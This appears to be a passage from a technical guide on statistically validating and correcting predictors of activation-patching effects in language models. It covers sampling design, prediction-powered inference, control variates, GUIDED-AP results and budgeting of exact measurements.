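Whether a predictor is good depends on its purpose. A search for important components needs the top of the ranking to be right, a comparison between prompts needs a consistent scale, and a regression needs prediction errors that are unrelated to its variables. Researchers should fix the purpose before anyone looks at the test results, or they may be tempted to choose one that fits the results.

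Cell biologists, for example, switch off a gene, much as an ablation switches off part of a network, and record how the activity of other genes changes. They then train models to predict these changes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which three such models performed close to chance on the reverse task of identifying which gene had caused a given change.

The check sample should be drawn at random from the cases to be analysed. Held-out training data is suitable only if it contains the same kind of cases. Talts and colleagues found that a fast approximation was slightly biased when estimating HIV prevalence in Kenya, where the rate was about 5.4%. They considered it good enough there but unsuitable for a country like Australia, with a rate of 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues suspected that their tidy prompts were a best case for attribution patching, so they also tested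 it on a pair of passages from ordinary text, where it did only somewhat worse.

The number of prompts usually matters more than the number of components. If *n* measurements come from prompts with *k* components each, and errors within a prompt correlate at *ρ*, they give about as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, measuring 200 components in each of five prompts is worth about 16 independent measurements, whereas measuring five components in each of 200 prompts is worth about 455. Both use 1,000 patches.

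The results should then be split by prompt family, component and task. If the analysis will include new prompt families, some families must be left out of training, because a random split would put near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. A bad result in one group may be due to chance. Among 20 groups of 20 cases, about one will have coverage of 75% or lower even if the true coverage is 90% in all of them. Measuring more cases in the group with the bad result will show whether the problem is real.

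### Adding rare large effects

A random sample may contain hardly any large effects, so a researcher who is searching for them has to oversample them and then correct for this by weighting each sampled case by 1/*π*, where *π* is the probability that it was chosen.

Suppose there are 100,000 combinations of component and prompt, and the predictor marks 1,000 as large. The researcher exactly measures 200 of the marked cases and 200 of the other 99,000. Each measured case then represents 5 cases if it was marked and 495 if it was not.

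| Predicted effect | Cases | Measured | Actually large | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Not large | 99,000 | 200 | 2 | 990 |

Without weights, the predictor seems to have found 120 of 122 large effects, or 98%. With weights, it found 600 of about 1,590, or 38%. The 38% is very uncertain because it depends on just two large effects among the unmarked cases. The 95% interval for the share of large effects among those cases runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the predictor may have found anywhere from 15% to 83% of all large effects.

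Sampling more of the unmarked cases would help narrow that range, especially cases that another method, such as attribution patching, ranks highly. Measuring more marked cases would hardly narrow it. Components that earlier research found to be important are also good test cases, but they aren't a random sample, so their results belong in a separate table.

Kramár and colleagues suggest a more efficient way to look for missed effects: patching random groups of the unmarked components. For each component, they compare the average result of the groups that include it with the average of those that don't. In one example, they excluded the top 1,024 components and tested the rest this way, averaging over many prompts. This took far fewer passes than measuring the 1,024 individually on every prompt. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between components can make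 its results misleading.

Researchers may also want to check results as they arrive and stop early, or concentrate on cases where they suspect a failure. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if someone keeps sampling until the answer looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for patching and ablation experiments that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. The method mixes ordinary and targeted sampling to keep the sampling weights from becoming extreme. In the paper's tests, an interval that adapts to the variance of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than a simpler version, and some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

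### High correlation with poor recall

No single score is enough to validate a predictor. For example, a model might have 1,000 attention heads, of which 805 have no effect, 190 have a moderate effect and five have a large effect. Predictor A is right about every head except the five with large effects, which it predicts will have no effect. Predictor B finds those five but is imprecise about the heads with moderate effects.

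| | Actual effect | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 inactive heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 190 moderate heads | 4 | 4 | 2 for half, 6 for half |
| 5 large heads | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Correlation with actual effects** | | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Typical (root mean square) error** | | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| **Top five found** | | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Predictor A has the higher correlation and the smaller error, but it is useless for finding the most important heads. The rank correlations are almost equal because five heads out of 1,000 hardly affect them. Predictor A is still the better choice for estimating a typical head's effect.

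A report on a predictor should include its typical error in the units of the measurement, its rank agreement, the share of the *k* largest effects among its top *k* predictions, and the coverage of any intervals it gives. The value of *k* should match the number of cases that someone will follow up. Kramár and colleagues report a further measure, the number of forward passes a method takes to find and confirm the *K* largest effects, including passes used on false leads. On their two tidy prompt pairs, their improved formula missed only a small minority of components, so a user who needs only 90% of the top components can use fewer passes.

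### Comparing with trivial predictors

A predictor can also score well by capturing only the differences that are easy to predict. Suppose the effects of attention heads have a variance of 9 between heads and a variance of 1 between prompts for the same head. A table of each head's average effect then correlates with the actual effects at 0.95, but it contains no information about how any head's effect changes from prompt to prompt.

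A trained predictor with a mean squared error of 0.8 would have 20% less error than the table, whose error is 1, but its correlation of about 0.96 would be only slightly higher than the table's. To study differences between prompts, researchers should subtract each head's average from both the predictions and the reference values before computing the correlation.

This problem has come up in the work on cells. *How Far Can Linear Go?* cites a study by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders in which a linear model matched or outperformed large neural networks at predicting the effects of genes left out of training. On another dataset, *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a trivial linear baseline beat every deep model it tested.

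*PerturBench* (2024) includes a baseline whose input doesn't identify the changed gene. A model that does no better than this baseline has probably learned to give the same answer for every gene. For patching effects, the equivalent baselines are a predictor whose input doesn't identify the patched component and another that doesn't receive the prompt. The nearest-neighbour method and the lookup table described earlier for trained explainers are worth trying too.

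It also helps to estimate the best score a method could reach. *The Delta Gap* tested a method that predicts a gene's result by copying the result of a similar known gene. The method scored 0.211 on its own and 0.592 when it used the true answers to choose which gene to copy. The known results therefore contained much better matches than the method found on its own, so judging similarity better could improve predictions a great deal without new experiments.

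### Repeating the analysis on reference values

A predictor that scores well on individual cases can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The most direct test is to run the planned analysis twice on the check sample, once with the predictions and once with the reference values. Because both runs use the same cases, any difference between the results comes from the predictor.

In the earlier example of rare names, the slope of effect against rarity was 1 for the actual effects and 0 for the predicted ones. With 200 exact measurements, the standard error of the actual slope would be about 0.07, so the disagreement would be obvious. The same comparison works for clusters, correlations between heads, and lists of top components.

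Agreement is weaker evidence when the check sample is small. If the two slopes were 0.5 and 0.4, and their difference had a standard error of 0.2, the predictor could still be failing to capture a large part of the relationship. It helps to decide in advance how large a difference would change the conclusion, and to collect enough measurements to detect it. The researcher can also use the same sample to correct the final estimate, as long as it wasn't used to retrain the predictor.

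When the target model changes, for example through fine-tuning, researchers can keep the same check cases but have to measure them again, because the old reference values are obsolete. They also need to retest the predictor when they use a new ablation method or a new kind of prompt. A few dozen measurements may be enough to show that the predictor has failed badly, so researchers can start with those and measure the full check sample only if the predictor passes.

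## Correcting predictions with a few exact measurements

Researchers can also use the check sample to correct a predictor's average error. Suppose a predictor puts the average effect of patching an attention head at 0.55 over 20,000 prompts. A researcher also runs the patch on 200 random prompts, where the predictions average 0.60 and the actual effects average 0.50. The predictions on this sample are too high by 0.10 on average, and subtracting that from 0.55 gives a corrected estimate of 0.45.

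### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this adjustment into a general method. With *N* predicted cases, *n* exactly measured ones, *g* for a prediction and *a* for a reference value, the estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i-g(x_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average residual in the check sample. If both sets of cases are random draws from the same population, the expected value is

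$$\mathbb{E}[g]+\mathbb{E}[a]-\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[a].$$

The predictor drops out, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Their quality affects only the variance. The two terms use separate cases, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a-g)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{N}.$$

Suppose the reference values have a variance of 1, and the predictor is calibrated (cases with a predicted effect of 3 have an actual effect of 3 on average) with an *R*² of 0.75. The predictions then have a variance of 0.75, and the residuals have a variance of 0.25. With 200 exact measurements alone, the standard error of the average is √(1/200), or 0.071. Adding 20,000 predictions reduces it to √(0.25/200 + 0.75/20,000), or 0.036. Without the predictor, the same precision would take about 777 exact measurements.

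Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the check sample. A hundred times as many predictions would lower the standard error only from 0.0359 to 0.0354. Without the correction, the standard error would be 0.006, but the estimate would be wrong. In the opening example, the 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.56, far from the corrected estimate of 0.45.

The method also works for medians, regression slopes and many other quantities. In the earlier example of rare names, the head's effect was *x* + *z*<sub>1</sub>, the predictor's output was *x* and the rarity of the name was *z*<sub>1</sub>. Regressing 20,000 predictions on rarity gives a slope of 0 with a standard error of 0.007. Regressing the 200 residuals on rarity gives a slope of exactly 1, because each residual is *z*<sub>1</sub>. The corrected slope is therefore 1 with a standard error of 0.007, compared with 0.071 from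 the exact measurements alone. These predictions are misleading alone, but they account for the variation unrelated to rarity. Real residuals would also contain other variation, so the gain would be smaller.

### Conditions for a valid correction

As in validation, the check sample must consist of random cases that the predictor did not train on. Residuals from training data are usually too small, so they would understate the correction and its uncertainty. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* with house prices predicted from satellite images. When they used the same houses for training and correction, the confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have.

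Researchers can use every exact measurement for both training and correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) divide the measurements into several parts and, for each part, train a predictor on the others. Each residual therefore comes from a predictor that did not train on that case. They found this consistently more powerful than using some measurements only for training and the rest only for correction.

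Sampling probabilities can differ between cases if the researcher knows them. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) shows that dividing each residual by its case's sampling probability keeps the corrected average unbiased. In the earlier search for rare effects, this weighting subtracts 400 false alarms from the predictor's count of 1,000 large effects and adds 990 missed ones, for the same total of 1,590 as before.

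The variance formula also assumes independent cases, so the researcher should average the residuals within each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation.

### Predictions as control variates

Another way to calculate the corrected estimate is to start from the exact measurements. The predictions average 0.60 on the 200 sampled prompts but 0.55 on all 20,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many prompts with large effects. Subtracting this difference of 0.05 from the measured average of 0.50 gives 0.45 again.

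Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a *control variate*. Its average is known and it is correlated with the quantity of interest, so the difference between its sample average and its known average can be used to estimate part of the sampling error in the other quantity. Survey researchers used the same formula, which they called the "difference estimator", long before machine learning.

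A control variate usually has a weight *λ*. If *ā* is the average reference value in the check sample, and *ḡ*<sub>n</sub> and *ḡ*<sub>N</sub> are the average predictions in the check sample and in the large set, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar a+\lambda\,(\bar g_N-\bar g_n).$$

The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When *N* is very large, the best weight and the resulting variance are

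$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{n},$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and reference values. The weight doesn't have to be exact. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that any weight between 0 and twice the best one reduces the variance.

The weight matters for predictors such as AT2, whose scores have no fixed units. If the predictions in the first example were three times too large, a weight of 1 would raise the standard error to 0.129, worse than the 0.071 from exact measurements alone. A weight of about one third brings it back to 0.036. But a single weight can't correct for a scale that changes from one text to the next.

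Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate the best weight from the check sample and write that their intervals "always improve" on those from exact measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because a small sample also gives a poor estimate of the weight. For normally distributed data and a practically unlimited number of predictions, the weighted estimate is better only if the correlation exceeds

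$$|\rho|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

The threshold is 0.07 with 200 exact measurements and 0.24 with 20. Using the same cases to choose the weight and estimate the average can also make the intervals too narrow. Choosing the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, avoids this but raises the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.35. A predictor worth using should easily exceed the threshold with 200 exact measurements, but with 20 it may be safer to fix the weight in advance.

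### Why individual predictions stay wrong

The correction adds the same number to every prediction, so it can't change their order or the correlations between them. In the first example, a typical individual prediction is off by 0.5 both before and after the correction. If a predictor is too high by 1 in half the cases and too low by 1 in the other half, the average residual is 0 and the correction does nothing.

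Correcting the average for a subgroup requires residuals from that subgroup. If a tenth of the prompts contain code, a check sample of 200 prompts includes only about 20 with code. With the same residual variance of 0.25, the standard error of the average for code prompts would be about 0.11.

A predictor may also help much more with one average than with another. For the two attention heads discussed earlier, 1.7% of actual effects exceed 3, but only 0.135% of predictions do. The correction makes the estimated share of effects above 3 unbiased. However, adding the predictions would reduce the standard error by only about 1%, because whether a prediction exceeds 3 is only weakly correlated (about 0.17) with whether the actual effect does. The benefit depends on how closely the predictions follow the quantity the researcher wants to average, and the overall correlation may greatly overstate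 this.

### GUIDED-AP within one prompt

Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to the attribution patching formula. Their method, GUIDED-AP, uses a few exact patches to learn the formula's errors. In the first of its two settings, it corrects the estimates for all the neurons in a layer on a single prompt.

The main experiments allow 256 exact measurements per layer. GUIDED-AP sorts the neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight equal groups and measures eight random neurons from each. These 64 neurons form the pilot. The other 192 measurements go to the largest remaining estimates. Measured neurons get their exact effects, and GUIDED-AP shifts every other estimate by the median residual of the pilot:

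$$\hat\Delta_i^{\text{new}}=\hat\Delta_i+\operatorname*{median}_{j\in\text{pilot}}\bigl(\Delta_j-\hat\Delta_j\bigr).$$

The median suits this purpose because a few neurons have very large errors. If five pilot residuals are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.204. Shifting every estimate by 0.204 would make most of them worse. The median beat the mean in all nine combinations of model and task, but it does not give an unbiased estimate of the average effect, as the mean residual does.

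A shared shift can reduce individual errors here because many of them have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's residuals had the same sign in roughly half the cases. A comparison method used the same running time to take exact measurements where the estimates were largest and left the other estimates uncorrected. GUIDED-AP's mean absolute error was lower than this method's by 17% on the recipient task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the right verb form. GUIDED-AP had the lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts for each task. The reductions in mean absolute error were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

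The absolute gains are small because attribution patching was already fairly accurate for these neurons. In a comparison on 30 prompts, the error on the recipient task fell from 1.29% of the total effect to 0.95%. Some of the shared error may be due to rounding. Every exact effect is a difference from the same baseline score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the residuals together. When Zhang and colleagues computed the final scores for the reference values more precisely and left the estimates unchanged, the error reductions on Gemma shrank to 10%, 23% and 15%.

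Whether the method saves time depends on the task. On the recipient task, exactly measuring the largest estimates took 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer to get below 1% error, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, the exact measurements took 32 patches and 0.4 seconds, while GUIDED-AP took 1.3 seconds. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not reach 1% error. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction offers little to someone who only wants those.

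### The wrong sample for a correction

Zhang and colleagues tried skipping the pilot and taking the median residual from the neurons with the largest estimates, which a researcher would measure anyway. This raised the error in eight of nine settings. The table shows the error on Gemma-2-9B relative to measuring the largest estimates without any shift. All three methods use 256 exact measurements.

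| Task | Largest estimates, no shift | Shift learned from the largest estimates | GUIDED-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The reported comparisons imply that this shift nearly quadrupled the error on subject–verb agreement for Qwen3-32B. Neurons with very large estimates tend to have unusual errors. For example, suppose the 256 largest estimates are typically 0.02 too high, while the other 14,080 are 0.001 too low. Lowering the others by 0.02 would make their errors 21 times as large.

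A representative pilot can be small. Pilots of 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons all reduced the error on Gemma, and 32 or 64 gave most of the benefit. Using those measurements on the pilot instead of on the neurons with the largest estimates reduced the improvement only slightly, by about 1.4 percentage points on subject–verb agreement.

### Corrections learned on earlier prompts

GUIDED-AP's second setting covers many prompts of the same task. Attribution patching's errors on a given attention head tend to go in the same direction across prompts, so errors measured on some prompts can correct the averages on others. Zhang and colleagues measured the 32 heads with the largest estimates on each of 50 prompts, or 1,600 patches in all. For each measured head, they then added its mean residual to its average attribution score over 100 new prompts. Heads they had never measured kept their original averages.

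The table shows the change in the mean absolute error of these averages, compared with uncorrected attribution patching.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 75% lower | 79% lower |
| Subject–verb agreement | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| Recipient | 5% higher | 52% higher |

The results for factual completion are impressive because the correction used no exact measurements on the new prompts and covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. In all six settings, averaging the exact effects without the attribution scores gave 6 to 15 times the error of the corrected averages. The gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically established.

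The 52% increase is consistent with selection bias. A head's residuals were measured only on prompts where its estimate was among the largest, and they may differ on other prompts. Suppose a head has a residual of −0.5 on ten such prompts and +0.1 on the other 40. Its true mean residual is −0.02, but the measured mean is −0.5. Adding −0.5 to the head's average would increase the error from 0.02 to 0.48. A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the true mean residual and is less than twice its size.

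Measuring heads at random would remove the bias, but 1,600 measurements would cover each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads only once or twice. Patching every head on all 50 prompts would require 57,600 measurements. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for factual completion, that would take about eight minutes, which seems practical for a long study.

They also estimated the errors from the network's curvature, which covers every head on every calibration prompt. Correcting the predictions with these estimates reduced the error by 46% on factual completion, less than the exact measurements did. On the recipient task with Qwen2.5, it reduced the error by about 8%, whereas the exact measurements had increased it. This fits the selection-bias explanation, although the curvature estimates also differ from the exact measurements in other ways.

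### Payback and the ten largest effects

Researchers can also use earlier errors to decide which heads to measure on each new prompt. For this they need the typical size of a head's error, regardless of sign. A head with a residual of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest has an average error of zero, so its average needs no correction, but the head is still well worth measuring on each prompt.

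With 16 exact measurements per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this use of GUIDED-AP lowered the error on the recipient task by 12% for Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error for both models, by 20% and 18%, because ranking heads by their estimated effects already found the largest errors.

Learning the errors is worthwhile only in long analyses. Zhang and colleagues project that learned choices of what to measure, where they help, make up for the effort of learning them after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts with 16 measurements each. For corrections to averages, the range is 500 to 2,700 prompts, as mentioned earlier. These projections are based on 100 test prompts. For a study of 100 prompts, measuring more of the items with the largest estimates was better in every setting.

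Lower average error also didn't produce a better list of important heads. Neither the exact measurements nor the curvature estimates were shown to improve the search for the ten heads with the largest average effects. In one test of choosing which heads to measure, the curvature estimates lowered the error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

### Bounding the effects nobody measured

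The random-group test of Kramár and colleagues can also put an upper limit on the size of the missed effects. They first set aside the components that AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, ranks highest. For each run, they then choose a random pair of prompts and patch each remaining component with a small probability, such as 1% or 3%.

For each component, let *d* be the average result of the runs that include it minus the average of those that don't, and let *s* be the standard error of this difference. The test starts from the assumption that the component's effect is at least *θ*, and computes

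$$t=\frac{\theta-|d|}{s}.$$

A large *t* is evidence against an effect of that size. The upper limit is the smallest *θ* that the test rejects for every remaining component at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose 100,000 components remain and a researcher makes 10,000 runs, patching each component with a probability of 3% in each run. Each component is then in about 300 groups. If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, *s* is about 0.029. Even if no component has any effect, the largest *d* would be about 0.13 by chance. The limit at 99% confidence would therefore be about 0.20. Four times as many runs would halve this limit. Setting aside the top components first helps because their large effects would otherwise make the results vary more.

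If components interact in pairs, the bias in *d* is the patching probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. With a probability of 3% and interactions that sum to 2, the bias is 0.06. A lower probability reduces the bias but puts each component in fewer groups.

The limit also applies only to average effects over the prompts. A component that raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0, so the test will not reveal it. Kramár and colleagues recommend the test to researchers who need to be more confident that they haven't missed anything important, and consider it optional for others.

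### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed number of exact measurements has to divide them among training a predictor, checking it on random cases, and verifying the largest findings. The random checks can both test the predictor and correct its averages, so correction doesn't require additional measurements.

If the main result is an average, too much training can make it worse. Suppose the reference values have a variance of 1, and a predictor trained on *T* measurements leaves a residual variance of 0.2 + 50/*T*. With 2,000 measurements in total and a very large number of predictions, the variance of the corrected average is

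$$\frac{0.2+50/T}{2000-T}.$$

The standard error is smallest, at 0.014, when *T* is 500. Using all 2,000 measurements without a predictor gives 0.022. Training on 1,800 and checking with 200 gives 0.034, so the better predictor produces a worse result than no predictor. If the residual variance had no floor and were proportional to 1/*T*, the best split would be half for training and half for checks. A floor shifts the balance towards checks, so training should get at most half the budget under this kind of learning curve. Cross-prediction with ten parts would use every measurement for both training and checking and reduce the standard error to roughly 0.011, but would require training ten predictors.

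The table gives starting points for a budget of 2,000.

| Main result | Training | Random checks | Largest findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average or a regression slope | 500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| A list of the largest patching effects | 0 | 500 | 1,500 |
| A prediction for every case | 1,800 | 200 | 0 |

The second row uses attribution patching instead of a trained predictor and gives a quarter of the budget to random measurements, as GUIDED-AP does. Some of these can be measurements of random groups, to limit how large a missed effect can be. In the third row, 200 checks are enough to estimate the predictor's mean squared error to within about 10%, if the errors are roughly normal and the cases are independent.

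Most studies combine these aims. A sensible order is to reserve one exact measurement for each individual effect that the conclusions will mention, then enough random checks to estimate the averages with the required precision, and to use only the rest of the measurement budget for training. A standard error of *s* requires a number of checks equal to about the residual variance divided by *s*², so a residual variance of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.02 require 625 checks. A pilot of about 50 random cases gives a first estimate of the residual variance. If the remaining budget is too small to train a predictor that beats attribution patching or a smaller version of the exact procedure, the researcher should skip the training and use that budget for additional exact measurements.
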